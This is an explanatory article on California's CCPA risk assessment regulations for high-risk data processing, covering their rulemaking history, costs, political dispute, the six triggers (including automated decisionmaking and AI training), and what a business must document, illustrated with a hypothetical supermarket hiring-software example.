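# California's privacy risk assessment rules for high-risk data processing

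## Where do the rules come from, and who must follow them?

Since 1 January 2026, companies covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), the state's general privacy statute, have had to assess the privacy risks of certain high-risk uses of personal data before starting them. A company weighs the benefits of the planned use against the risks to the people concerned, and records part of that work in a risk assessment report. It must also file information about its assessments with the state's privacy regulator, the CPPA, including an executive's statement under penalty of perjury that the company conducted them. The first filings are due by 1 April 2028, according to the CPPA's announcement, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*. The company does not have to submit the reports themselves unless the CPPA or the state Attorney General demands them,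 according to a summary by the privacy think tank FPF (2025).

The regulator is the California Privacy Protection Agency ("the agency", or CPPA), which has also called itself CalPrivacy since September 2025. The risk assessment rules are sections 7150 to 7157 of its regulations, known together as Article 10.

### The mandate in Proposition 24

California voters approved Proposition 24 in November 2020. It amended the CCPA and, as CalPrivacy's *Annual Report 2025* recounts, established the agency to implement and enforce the law. It also required the agency to write regulations on a list of subjects, including risk assessments, so the agency could not have chosen to leave them out.

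The key provision is Civil Code section 1798.185(a)(14)(B), which older documents cite as (a)(15)(B). It requires businesses whose processing of personal information "presents significant risk to consumers' privacy or security" to submit a risk assessment to the agency "on a regular basis". The CPPA (2023) reproduced the wording at the start of an early draft. The assessment must identify the benefits of the processing, whether to the business, to consumers or to anyone else, and weigh them against the risks to consumers' rights. The goal is "restricting or prohibiting the processing" where the privacy risks outweigh the benefits.

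The provision does not list what counts as a "significant risk", so the agency had to write that list. Most of the later disagreement was over how long it should be.

### Who is a "business", and who is a "consumer"

The duty falls on a "business", which in the CCPA means a for-profit organisation that does business in California, decides why and how to process consumers' personal information, and meets at least one of three thresholds:

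- annual gross revenue above $26.625 million in the preceding calendar year
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households a year
- earning at least half of annual revenue from selling or sharing personal information

The revenue figure was originally $25 million. The agency raised it for inflation from 1 January 2025 (Orrick, *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025*, 2024). The agency adjusts the figure every odd-numbered year. It must post the next one by 15 January 2027, according to the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack. A company can qualify without being located in California, as the law firm Jackson Lewis notes.

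A "consumer" is any California resident, even one who never buys anything from the business. Employees, job applicants and contractors count. A temporary exemption kept employment data outside most of the CCPA until it expired at the start of 2023, and one of the Article 10 triggers (the six processing activities that require an assessment) specifically concerns people in these roles.

Non-profits and public bodies generally fall outside the definition of a business. Most of the other exemptions cover types of data rather than whole companies. For instance, the CCPA does not apply to medical information under the federal health privacy law HIPAA, or to personal information that financial firms handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. A bank may therefore need no risk assessment for its customers' loan files but still need one for data about its job applicants or website visitors.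 The agency took the same approach to insurers, whose data is covered by the CCPA unless it is subject to the state's Insurance Code.

"Personal information" is anything that identifies a particular consumer or household or could reasonably be linked with one. It excludes publicly available, deidentified and aggregate information. Since January 2025 the definition has expressly included data in AI systems that can output personal information. "Sensitive personal information" is a narrower class: government identification numbers, account log-ins, precise location, health, genetic and biometric data, racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, immigration status, the contents of private messages and, also since 2025, neural data.

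"Selling" means making personal information available to a third party for money or anything else of value. "Sharing" means only disclosing it to a third party for advertising based on tracking people across different websites and services, whether or not anyone pays. A shop that lets an advertising network's tracker run on its website for that purpose is sharing personal information.

In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, the economic study that state law required before the rulemaking, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated that the rules would cover 52,326 companies. Of these, 24,667 qualified on revenue. The rest were smaller firms in industries where large data holdings seemed plausible. The economists counted every smaller firm in those industries, which they conceded was probably far too many. If no firm with fewer than five employees handles the data of 100,000 people,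 the group of smaller firms shrinks by about four fifths. But the economists also left out all firms with no physical presence in California, so the total is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

### From first comments to final text

The CPPA invited preliminary comments from 10 February to 27 March 2023 and received over 1,000 pages. It sent draft text to its five-member board in September 2023, with some provisions still presented as options for discussion, and a further draft followed in December. Nearly 400 people attended three public sessions in May 2024.

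The CPPA opened formal rulemaking on 22 November 2024. Besides risk assessments, the package covered annual cybersecurity audits and new consumer rights over automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), meaning technology that handles personal information and whose computations wholly or largely take the place of a human decision-maker. After the Los Angeles wildfires, the agency extended the comment period to 19 February 2025. It published a much narrower text on 9 May and took comments until 2 June. It made no further substantive changes, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

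On 24 July 2025, the board voted 5–0 to adopt the regulations, according to Metaverse Law's *CCPA Draft Regulations Sent for Final Approval*. The Office of Administrative Law, which reviews new state regulations, approved them on 22 September, and its *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) set 1 January 2026 as the effective date.

### What the agency expected the rules to cost

The main argument against the package was its cost, which the agency itself estimated at $3.5 billion in the first year. Behnke and colleagues estimated that risk assessments would account for $207 million, or about 6 percent, of that total. They assumed each assessment would take a firm 120 hours at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. Because they did not know how many firms would have to do an assessment, they averaged three scenarios (25, 50 and 100 percent of covered firms).

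The economists said this figure was low for the work involved. They counted only what the rules would add to existing law, which they took to be mainly organising and recording information that companies already needed to have. They noted that a complete assessment typically takes months and involves several employees. They also made no assumption about how many assessments each firm would need.

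The May 2025 text cut the first-year estimate by 64 percent, to about $1.2 billion (WSGR Data Advisor, *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations*, 2025). The ten-year total fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion.

| Part of the package | First year, original estimate | Ten years, final estimate | Share of final ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $3.4 billion | 71% |
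| Risk assessments | $207 million | $621 million | 13% |
| ADMT rules | $835 million | $448 million | 9% |
| Updates to existing rules | $369 million | $328 million | 7% |

Very little of the saving came from risk assessments. The CPPA reckoned that the narrower text would spare 2 percent of the firms that had faced an assessment and take 10 percent off the hours, which together lower the cost by roughly 12 percent. The corresponding cut for the ADMT rules was 83 percent. (A widely read CalMatters story, LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules, giving Big Tech more leeway*, gave the first-year saving as a fall from $834 million to $143 million. Those figures match the ADMT part alone.)

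Only part of the audit saving came from lighter duties. The agency also spread the audits over three years, which moves costs out of the first year without removing them. And it decided that existing law already required some of the security work whose cost it had previously attributed to the new rules.

The estimated benefits are much larger than the costs but much less informative. The CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts them at $282 billion over ten years, up from $186 billion before the narrowing. All of this is avoided cybercrime losses, and the agency acknowledged that it lacked the information to divide them between audits and risk assessments. There is no official estimate of how much risk assessments benefit privacy.

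### The pressure to narrow the text

Business groups complained that the rules went beyond the statute and cost too much. In its February 2025 comments, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) argued that the agency was using a privacy mandate to regulate AI in general, and that the proposed risk assessments looked more like AI impact assessments. It also thought the agency's $3.5 billion cost estimate was too low. CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) cites a critical review which found that the agency had underestimated pay rates, omitted out-of-state companies that sell into California, and ignored ongoing productivity losses.

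Eighteen state legislators made a similar case on 19 February 2025. In the Members of the California Legislature's *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), they told the board to redraft all of its regulations to minimise costs, citing the $3.5 billion and 98,000 initial job losses from the agency's own study. They did not mention the avoided costs, which the California Department of Finance (2024) had summarised as averaging $18.6 billion a year over the first decade. The letter's lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, confirmed in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025) that the Chamber had drafted it.

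Governor Gavin Newsom then wrote to the board on 23 April, according to Fisher Phillips' *Battle Over California's Proposed AI Rules*. He warned of "significant unintended consequences" and "substantial costs", and said the agency could do what Proposition 24 required "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". The board had already told staff to narrow the ADMT rules on 4 April, and Newsom's letter welcomed that decision, as Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) shows. But in passages quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*, he also wrote that his office had been raising these concerns with agency staff for a year, so the pressure began before the board's decision.

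Board members had their own reasons for the changes. Alastair Mactaggart feared lawsuits that would overwhelm a small staff with paperwork, KQED reported. Others wanted to leave the legislature room to write a general AI law, according to IAPP's *CPPA Board tees up new consultation*. The agency's official explanation for change after change was that it wanted to simplify implementation for businesses "at this time", and it reserved the right to revisit the main definitions. The chair, Jennifer Urban, described the new ADMT rules as "cut to the bone". On the day of adoption, CalChamber (2025) still complained that the board had ignored some 400 pages of comments, and it predicted significant harm to the state's economy.

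### The case against narrowing

Privacy, labour and consumer groups thought the agency was giving up something voters had asked for. In an open letter of 15 April 2025, TechEquity (2025) and its co-signers urged the board to proceed "as directed by the state's voters" and said that the agency had the democratic authority to act. Jake Snow of the ACLU of Northern California answered the charge of overreach by telling KQED that rules about AI belong to privacy law because they govern people's control over information about them and over its use in ways that affect their lives. On this view, the legislators and the Governor had misread the mandate, and retreating from the rules would depart from Proposition 24.

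The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, welcomed the early draft of the rules in *Draft California Risk Assessment Regulations Are a Promising Start*. It wanted assessments to be more than a "box-checking exercise", and expected them to give regulators and the public information about dangerous processing that they could not otherwise get. Each cut to the triggers, required documentation or filings removes some of that information. In *Californians Deserve Better Than Newsom's DOGE But Better*, EPIC objected in particular to the loss of behavioural advertising as a trigger. The agency could count the savings to businesses in dollars, but it never tried to measure the resulting loss to consumers.

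Critics also objected to how the rules were written. EPIC (2025) told the agency that "every iteration" had been weaker than the last, and blamed industry lobbyists and the Governor. A wider group said in EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking* that it was "deeply disappointed". They had some grounds for suspicion. Ashkan Soltani, then the agency's executive director, said in 2024 that businesses and their representatives accounted for 90 percent of the comments on the drafts before that year's public sessions, LAist reported. By May 2025 Soltani had left, and so had Vinhcent Le, the board member who led the drafting of the AI rules. Even Brandie Nonnecke, a board member who voted for the narrower text, warned at the May meeting that if industry decides what a risk assessment looks like in practice, "they're writing the exam by which they're graded". None of this proves that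 lobbying caused any particular cut, and several cuts brought California closer to the privacy laws of other jurisdictions, which was one of the agency's stated aims.

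## Which uses of personal data require an assessment?

A business does not have to judge for itself whether a planned use of personal data presents "significant risk". If the use appears in section 7150(b) of the regulations, the business must assess it, and otherwise Article 10 requires nothing. The CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) contain six triggers:

1. selling or sharing personal information
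2. processing sensitive personal information
3. using ADMT for a significant decision about a consumer
4. using automated processing to infer things about applicants, students or workers from systematic observation of them
5. using automated processing to infer things about people from their presence in a sensitive location
6. processing personal information in order to train certain kinds of technology

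Any one trigger is enough to require an assessment, and none has a minimum number of people or records. The November 2024 proposal had only four numbered triggers. The final list is longer because the agency split one of them, but it covers less processing. *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025) points out that the agency could change the list again in a future rulemaking.

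### Selling and sharing

Sharing personal information can trigger an assessment even for ordinary websites. A post on the legal blog network LexBlog lists third-party cookies and tracking technologies among the common practices that can require one. One of the agency's examples is a budgeting app where users enter their income and other financial details. The company plans to show them ads for payday loans on other websites, based on what their finances suggest about their interests and reliability. It must do an assessment because it plans to share personal information.

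The November 2024 draft would also have required an assessment when a business profiled people for behavioural advertising. The CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) defined this as targeting advertisements using a person's activity, whether across different companies' sites or within a company's own. The agency later removed this requirement to reduce the number of assessments.

Much online advertising still needs an assessment, though, because advertising based on cross-site tracking involves "sharing" personal information, which alone triggers the requirement. National Law Review's *CalPrivacy Highlights Regulatory Changes for 2026* (2025) lists targeted advertising among the practices that businesses must assess.

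The list of uses that require an assessment no longer includes advertising that a company bases only on what people do on its own sites and apps. For example, a shop does not need an assessment merely because it advertises baby clothes on its website to a customer who looked at prams there last week. The change presumably most benefits companies that can target advertising using only data from their own services.

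### Sensitive personal information

Sensitive personal information also includes union membership, sexual orientation and information about a person's sex life. Any personal information about a child under 16 counts too, if the business knows the child's age or wilfully disregards it. Plans that look harmless can therefore require an assessment. In one of the CPPA's examples, a toy shop must do an assessment because it collects children's names, addresses and birthdays on paper forms so that it can post them a birthday coupon.

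Processing sensitive data is enough to require an assessment, even if the company does not sell the data or use it for anything unusual. Another of the agency's examples is a dating app that plans to send users' precise location, ethnicity and medical information to its analytics firm.

There is one exception, for routine personnel work. A business needs no assessment when it processes the sensitive information of its employees or independent contractors "solely and specifically" for these purposes:

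- administering pay
- determining and storing employment authorisation
- administering employment benefits
- providing reasonable accommodation as required by law
- reporting wages as required by law

The agency added reasonable accommodation, meaning adjustments for workers who need them, after public comments. The exception does not mention job applicants, and it leaves out much ordinary human resources work. The employment law firm Littler argues that employers may need assessments in "an unexpectedly broad set of circumstances", because "processing" means any operation on personal information. Its examples include collecting an employee's text messages to investigate alleged sexual harassment and giving the police an employee's Social Security number at their request. Neither purpose is on the list above, so Littler's reading seems right.

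### Automated decisions about people

The ADMT trigger has two parts: the technology must count as ADMT, and the decision must count as significant.

To be ADMT, technology must at least "substantially replace" human decisionmaking, which means that the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, that person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
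- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the technology is not ADMT and this trigger does not apply, even if the reviewer relies heavily on the output. A manager who approves a batch of rejections without opening them does not meet the conditions, nor does a junior employee who reads every file but cannot overrule the software. Francis and Gluck consider the conditions relatively hard to meet and expect questions about automated scoring systems with limited human oversight, such as those used in credit and hiring.

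The November 2024 proposal also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, meaning that a person uses the output as a key factor, so adding a proper reviewer would not have been enough to avoid the ADMT trigger. The CPPA's example was a score that a human reviewer treats as a primary factor in a significant decision. California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules, kept a similarly broad test. According to Francis and Gluck, its regulations can apply to a hiring system that influences or supports a decision even when a human makes the final decision. An employer could therefore avoid the ADMT trigger by adding a reviewer and still have duties under the discrimination rules.

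Everyday tools such as spreadsheets, calculators, databases and spam filters are not ADMT, provided that they do not replace human decisionmaking. The 2024 proposal gave two examples. A manager who used a spreadsheet to total the scores that colleagues gave each junior employee, then used the totals to decide on promotions, was not using ADMT, because the spreadsheet only organised human judgements. A business that used a spreadsheet to run a regression on its best managers' data, then promoted the junior employees who most resembled them, was using ADMT. The agency deleted the examples as unnecessary but kept the condition, to make clear that companies cannot avoid the ADMT rules by using an exempt tool to make significant decisions without human involvement.

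A significant decision is one that results in the "provision or denial" of something in one of five areas:

| Area | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Financial or lending services | Credit and loans, transferring or exchanging money, deposit and checking accounts, check cashing, instalment plans |
| Housing | Any home or sleeping place, permanent or temporary, except where the decision depends solely on vacancy or on receiving payment |
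| Education | Admission, degrees and other credentials, suspension and expulsion |
| Employment and contracting | Hiring, pay and bonuses, allocation of work (for employees only), promotion, demotion, suspension and termination |
| Healthcare services | Diagnosis, prevention or treatment of disease or impairment, and assessment or care of a person's health |

Advertising to a consumer is never a significant decision.

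The proposal had also covered insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services. It had included decisions about "access to" any of the listed services, as well as decisions to provide or deny them. Francis and Gluck give the example of a navigation app that directs someone to a hospital, which might have counted as deciding on access to healthcare. Removing "access to" excluded many such marginal cases and intermediate steps.

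The agency cited simpler implementation and consistency with other laws, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the Colorado Privacy Act. Consistency justifies the wording better than it justifies the missing subjects. Other states' general privacy laws often refer to the "provision or denial" of services, but according to Francis and Gluck, they also commonly list insurance, criminal justice and essential goods. The loss of insurance may matter less than it appears to, since the CCPA already excluded information subject to the Insurance Code.

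### Inferences from observation and location

Two of the triggers cover the use of software to infer a person's intelligence, ability, aptitude, performance at work, economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, predispositions, behaviour or movements. They apply whether or not anyone then makes a decision about the person, so having a human reviewer does not remove the need for an assessment.

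One of these triggers applies when a business draws its inferences from "systematic observation" of someone acting as a job applicant, employee, independent contractor, student or applicant to an educational programme. The CPPA defines this as "methodical and regular or continuous observation", and its examples include video and audio recording, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth tracking, drones, location trackers and licence-plate recognition. A warehouse needs an assessment if it continuously tracks its workers' movements and uses software to rate their reliability. Recording security footage that no software analyses does not require one under this trigger.

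The definition of "performance at work" excludes a worker's union membership, interest in other jobs, and location when off duty or on a break. Inferring those things can still require an assessment, because the rules separately cover inferences about a person's interests, predispositions and location.

The work and education trigger can apply to a system that the ADMT trigger does not cover. In one of the agency's examples, an employer records job interviews on video and uses emotion-recognition software to decide whom to hire, "without human involvement", which makes the software ADMT. If a recruiter reviewed the results properly, it would no longer be ADMT, but the employer would still be using software to infer things about applicants from recordings of them. It is less clear whether one recorded interview is systematic observation, but an employer that records every applicant in the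 same way would be unwise to assume that it isn't.

The other trigger concerns inferences based on someone's presence in a sensitive location. The definition of a sensitive location is a closed list:

- healthcare facilities, including hospitals, doctors' offices, urgent care facilities and community clinics
- pharmacies
- domestic violence shelters
- food pantries
- housing and emergency shelters
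- educational institutions
- political party offices
- legal services offices
- union offices
- places of worship

The agency was concerned that people may not expect a company to track their visits to a clinic and infer which treatments interest them. It made an exception for businesses that use personal information only to deliver goods to someone at such a place or to drive them there. The exception followed a concern raised by board member Mactaggart, which Privacy World illustrates with the example of a nurse who orders a pizza to work.

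The November 2024 version was far broader. It covered profiling through systematic observation of any "publicly accessible place", including shopping malls, restaurants, cinemas, streets and parks. A mall that tracks shoppers' phones to infer their preferences no longer meets this trigger, but it may still need an assessment if the tracking produces precise location data, which is sensitive personal information wherever the person is.

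### Training

According to Francis and Gluck, no other state's general privacy law requires an assessment specifically for training AI systems on personal information. California's trigger applies when a business processes personal information that it intends to use to train either of the following:

- ADMT for a significant decision
- facial recognition, emotion recognition, or other technology that verifies people's identity or identifies or profiles them physically or biologically

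Physical or biological profiling means automated analysis of someone's body, including their voice, facial expressions and gestures. Such technology counts even if nobody uses it to make decisions. The CPPA's example is a technology company that plans to extract faceprints from people's photographs to train its facial recognition.

The regulations define "train" broadly, as any process by which a technology finds patterns in data, learns a sequence of steps or is taught to produce a particular kind of output. The agency's examples include adjusting the parameters of an algorithm used for ADMT and iterating the datasets fed into it. Training therefore includes adjusting an existing model, so a company that retunes its credit-scoring model on customers' data is training it each time.

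"Intends to use" is also broader than it sounds. A business intends a use if it does any of the following, or plans to:

- uses the thing itself
- permits others to use it
- advertises or markets its use

"It" could mean either the personal information or the technology being trained. Grammatically, the phrase refers to the personal information. On that reading, an employer that lets a software vendor train hiring software on its applicants' records is covered, even though the employer trains nothing itself. But it would be odd to advertise the use of personal information for training, so the drafters may have meant the technology. That reading would cover a developer that markets a model for significant decisions but never makes any itself. A cautious company would plan for both readings.

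Even so, the test is narrower than the one in the November 2024 draft. The law firm Alston & Bird explains that a business needs an assessment if it intends to train ADMT for one of the listed purposes, and that it is no longer enough that the technology could be used for one. The agency also removed the references to artificial intelligence, generating deepfakes (fake audio, images or video of real people, presented as authentic) and operating generative models. A company can now train a chatbot on its customers' emails without meeting this trigger, as long as it doesn't intend any of the listed uses. It might still meet the sensitive information trigger, for example if the emails discuss people's health and the company analyses that information.

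### The dispute over authority to regulate AI

Business groups complained that the agency was using a privacy mandate to regulate AI, and their complaint was partly about who should make such rules. CalChamber told the agency that the draft encroached on efforts by the Legislature and the Governor to strike a balance on ADMT and conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. After the agency narrowed the text, it received comments in the next round saying that its key definitions still covered tools beyond its intended scope and had no meaningful connection to privacy.

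The CPPA replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that the definitions were within its authority and served the purposes of the CCPA. It later deleted the term "artificial intelligence" without conceding the point. The agency explained in its final statement of reasons that it did not need the definition because the CCPA and the regulations may apply to personal information processed by AI "whether stated expressly or not".

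The agency has the stronger argument on the final text. Proposition 24 required it to write rules on ADMT as well as on risk assessments, and all six triggers require a business to process personal information. The objection was stronger against the November 2024 draft, which defined AI broadly enough to include large language models and treated the capacity to generate deepfakes as a reason for an assessment. It is fair to ask whether the Legislature would be a better place to settle such questions, but that does not affect what the statute already allows.

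Advocates objected, by contrast, that the final scope is too small. EPIC concentrated on the removal of behavioural advertising, but the change to the definition of ADMT may matter more. Suppose a landlord's staff properly review every automated tenant score but nearly always follow it. The landlord would have needed an assessment under the 2024 proposal but no longer needs one under the ADMT trigger, although the rejected tenants are probably no better off. The agency responded that it chose to focus on higher-risk uses for now.

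### An example: hiring software

A hypothetical supermarket chain, large enough to be a business under the CCPA, has developed its own software to score job applications. The software automatically rejects the lowest-scoring applicants, and a recruiter reads the remaining applications and decides whom to hire. The chain is also developing a new version that will work the same way, and plans to train it on past applicants' records.

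| What the chain does | Does it need an assessment? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects low-scoring applicants automatically | Yes | This is ADMT for a significant decision: hiring is on the list, and nobody reviews the rejections |
| Has a recruiter decide on the remaining applicants, with the scores as an aid | Not under the ADMT trigger | The recruiter understands the scores, reads the applications and has authority to decide |
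| Trains the new version on past applicants' records | Yes | The chain intends to use the new version as ADMT for hiring |
| Asks applicants about their immigration status | Yes | This is sensitive information, and the personnel exception does not mention applicants |
| Uses employees' Social Security numbers for legally required wage reports | No | The personnel exception covers this |
| Lets an advertising network track visitors to its careers page so that it can target them elsewhere | Yes | This is sharing personal information |

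Suppose the chain has a recruiter check every rejection. If the recruiter understands the score, looks at the rest of the application and can reverse the result, the software is no longer ADMT. Training the new version no longer requires an assessment either, as long as the chain plans to use that version only with the same kind of review. The chain must still do an assessment for the question about immigration status and for the tracker on its careers page.

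The chain might prefer a cheaper arrangement, in which the software ranks all the applicants and the recruiter reads only the top fifty applications. But then nobody reads the rest, and the chain has arguably rejected those applicants on the software's output alone. It would still need an assessment under the ADMT trigger.

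## What must a business weigh, and what must it write down?

Section 7152(a) of the CPPA's regulations divides weighing privacy risks against benefits into nine parts. A business must include seven of them in its risk assessment report, but it can leave the other two, the benefits and the harms, out of the report.

### The nine parts of an assessment

The business starts by stating its purpose. It cannot use generic terms such as "to improve our services", but it could say that it wants to answer people's privacy requests faster. Some commenters asked for more freedom because companies cannot foresee every improvement a product will need. The CPPA replied that existing rules already require businesses to state their purposes specifically, and that they need a specific purpose to identify the risks and benefits.

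Next, the business lists the categories of personal information it will process, including any sensitive ones, and identifies the minimum it needs for the purpose. It then describes how the processing will work:

- how it will collect, use, disclose and keep the information, and where the information comes from
- how long it will keep each category or, if it doesn't know yet, how it will decide
- how it interacts with the people concerned, and why
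- roughly how many people's information it will process
- what it tells those people about the processing, and how
- which service providers, contractors and third parties receive the information (by name or by category), and why

Some commenters objected that a company cannot know before launch how many people will use a product. The agency answered that an approximate number is enough and that the company can update it later.

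A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must also explain the technology's logic, including any assumptions and limitations. It must identify the output and how it will use that output to make the decision. The agency reasons that the logic can itself be the source of the risk, for example if the developer trained the system on inaccurate or biased data. A business that must do an assessment only for another reason, such as training ADMT on personal data, doesn't have to explain the logic or the output.

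The fourth part is the benefits, which the business must again describe specifically. Money it expects to make from the processing counts as a benefit. An earlier draft, the CPPA's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024), would also have required the business to estimate the profit where possible. The agency removed that sentence as duplicative, although no other provision requires an estimate.

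The fifth part is the negative impacts on consumers' privacy, along with their sources and causes. The regulations give eight kinds of example:

- security breaches and loss of access to data
- unlawful discrimination
- loss of control over one's information
- coercion, including consent obtained through a dark pattern (a design that tricks or pressures people)
- economic harm, such as higher prices or lower pay based on profiling
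- physical harm
- damage to reputation
- psychological harm, such as distress after a company discloses that someone bought a pregnancy test

These are impacts that a business "may consider", so the list is neither complete nor compulsory.

The business must then record any safeguards it plans to use. Suggested safeguards include encryption, access controls, and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. For ADMT, they also include policies and training to make sure that the technology works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Finally, the business must record whether it will go ahead with the processing, who supplied the information for the assessment, and who reviewed or approved it and when.

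### The supermarket chain's assessment

The hypothetical supermarket chain from the previous section uses its own software to reject low-scoring job applicants automatically. Its assessment of that use might look like this:

| Part | The chain's entry | In the report? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Fill shop-floor vacancies in three weeks instead of five | Yes |
| 2. Personal information | Work history, availability and answers to a questionnaire. The software does not need applicants' immigration status | Yes |
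| 3. Operation | About 40,000 people a year apply through the careers page, which has a notice about the software. A cloud provider stores the applications for four years | Yes |
| 3. Logic of the ADMT | The software compares applicants with past employees who stayed for at least a year. It assumes that similar people will also stay, and is less reliable for people with unusual careers | Yes |
| 3. Output and its use | A score from 0 to 100. The software rejects anyone below 30 | Yes |
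| 4. Benefits | Applicants hear back sooner, and recruiters save about 6,000 hours a year | No |
| 5. Negative impacts | The software may wrongly reject carers and disabled people, because few past employees had long gaps in their work history | No |
| 6. Safeguards | Quarterly comparison of rejection rates between groups, encryption, limited staff access | Yes |
| 7. Decision | Go ahead | Yes |
| 8. Sources of information | Names of the recruitment manager and the software's lead developer | Yes |
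| 9. Approval | Date, and the name and position of the head of personnel, who can stop the project | Yes |

Someone who reads only the report learns that the chain compares rejection rates and decided to go ahead. They don't learn why it went ahead, or that it already expects the software to treat carers and disabled people unfairly. None of the nine parts requires the chain to record whether it found that the risks outweighed the benefits.

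The chain also plans to train a new version on past applicants' records. An assessment of the training alone would not need the two rows on logic and output, but the chain would have to add them once it planned to use the new version to reject people.

### Why the report omits benefits and harms

The November 2024 draft required businesses to document all nine parts. The CPPA said in its final statement of reasons that it dropped the requirement to document the benefits and negative impacts "to simplify implementation for businesses at this time".

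The change makes it hard for a reader to check the assessment. If a report omits an obvious harm, the reader can't tell whether the business never thought of it or considered it and chose not to write it down. The safeguards give some clues, but the agency also deleted a requirement to explain how each safeguard addresses the harms and how far it reduces them. A reader may therefore see that a company encrypts its data without learning what problem remains.

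Several other requirements for ADMT disappeared at the same time. Under the CPPA's draft, a business had to identify what it was doing to keep the data accurate, representative and up to date, and whether it had evaluated the technology to check that it worked as intended and did not discriminate. If it had bought the technology, it had to identify whether it had reviewed the supplier's own evaluation. In one of the draft's examples, a company finds that poor-quality photographs make its facial recognition match the wrong people. The company would have had to identify how it would ensure that it used only good-quality photographs.

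Critics told the CPPA that these cuts reduced oversight of ADMT to "little more than basic recordkeeping" and let companies deploy untested systems. The agency disagreed, saying that businesses must still identify risks and safeguards and must update the assessment after a material change, so they cannot ignore harms that emerge later.

That reply depends on businesses keeping better records than the rules require. A change is material if, among other things, it makes a "previously identified" negative impact worse or more likely. A company that never wrote down its negative impacts will find it hard to judge whether one has become worse or more likely, or to show that it did the whole assessment. A sensible company would therefore document all nine parts, though its lawyers may worry about creating a written list of known harms.

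Critics also objected that the omission conflicts with the CCPA and weakens the agency's oversight. The agency answered that the report gives it the information it needs. The statutory objection is the critics' strongest, because the CCPA describes the assessment that businesses submit as one that identifies and weighs the benefits and risks, and a report without either fits that description poorly.

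### Could the rules compel speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies express opinions. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2024) applied that principle to another Californian assessment requirement, in the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which covers online services that children are likely to use. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed that a trade association of online businesses would probably succeed in challenging the Act's requirement to "opine on and mitigate the risk" that children see harmful material. According to National Law Review, the court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and found the law's assessments unconstitutional on their face.

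Commenters also raised compelled speech during the CPPA's rulemaking. They argued that the notices businesses must give people before using automated decisionmaking technology could force companies to disclose judgements about the technology's output. The agency replied that the rules "do not compel judgments" and require only limited, necessary information.

That answer would be harder to give about risk assessments, because deciding whether risks outweigh benefits is a judgement. But the case does not apply straightforwardly, because the children's law made companies assess the danger of content, which is itself speech, whereas Article 10 covers what companies do with personal data. The report is also mostly factual, and businesses no longer have to write down the two parts that most resemble opinions, the benefits and the negative impacts.

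This probably makes the final rules easier to defend in court, but that may not be why the agency made the change. The agency said the change would simplify implementation, and did not mention the First Amendment in its explanation.

### What happens if the risks outweigh the benefits?

Under section 7154 of the November 2024 draft, a business "must not process personal information" for a triggering activity if the privacy risks outweighed the benefits. The final section 7154, retitled "Goal of a Risk Assessment", gives "restricting or prohibiting" such processing as the goal but does not instruct businesses to stop. The CPPA explained that it wanted to restate the CCPA's goal in the regulations so that the goal and the requirements are in one place.

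On a narrow reading, section 7154 now only states the purpose of risk assessments, and a business may go ahead with the processing whatever the result. The wording supports this reading, and so does the history, since the agency first wrote a prohibition and then replaced it.

On a broader reading, a business must restrict or abandon its plan if it finds that the risks outweigh the benefits. Section 7152 requires the business to determine whether they do, and that requirement would have little point if the answer made no difference. The CPPA has not ruled this reading out. When commenters complained that it had turned a ban into an aspiration, it replied that it has enforcement authority "if a business is not complying with the law". That reply leaves open whether a business breaks the law by going ahead when the risks are greater.

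The narrow reading seems more likely to be right, but section 7154 may not be the agency's only tool. Section 7002 of the same regulations requires businesses' use of personal information to be necessary and proportionate. A company that had concluded its plan would do more harm than good would struggle to call the plan proportionate. But the agency would first have to find out about that conclusion, and the report doesn't have to include it.

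The regulations also leave unclear what counts as an adequate assessment. They provide no scale for the severity of harms and no method for comparing, say, a small convenience for millions of people with a serious harm to a few hundred. The rules for cybersecurity audits in the same package are much stricter. An auditor must be independent, follow the profession's accepted standards, and rely mainly on specific evidence rather than management's assertions. For risk assessments, the business can do all the work itself and decide how much evidence is enough.

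Critics of the final text called self-certification inadequate and wanted a formal process, with hearings and orders, for the agency to reject a company's weighing. The agency considered such a process unnecessary and denied that businesses can certify themselves, since they must still meet the requirements. On the other side, one commenter was pleased that assessments are not "standards-driven", while another complained that a business cannot easily evaluate something as subjective as psychological harm to an "average consumer".

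### Who takes part, and who approves

The business must involve the employees whose jobs include taking part in the processing. For example, whoever decides how to collect the data must explain the method to the people doing the assessment. Some commenters feared this would involve large numbers of staff. The agency replied that each business can decide how to meet the requirement within its own processes.

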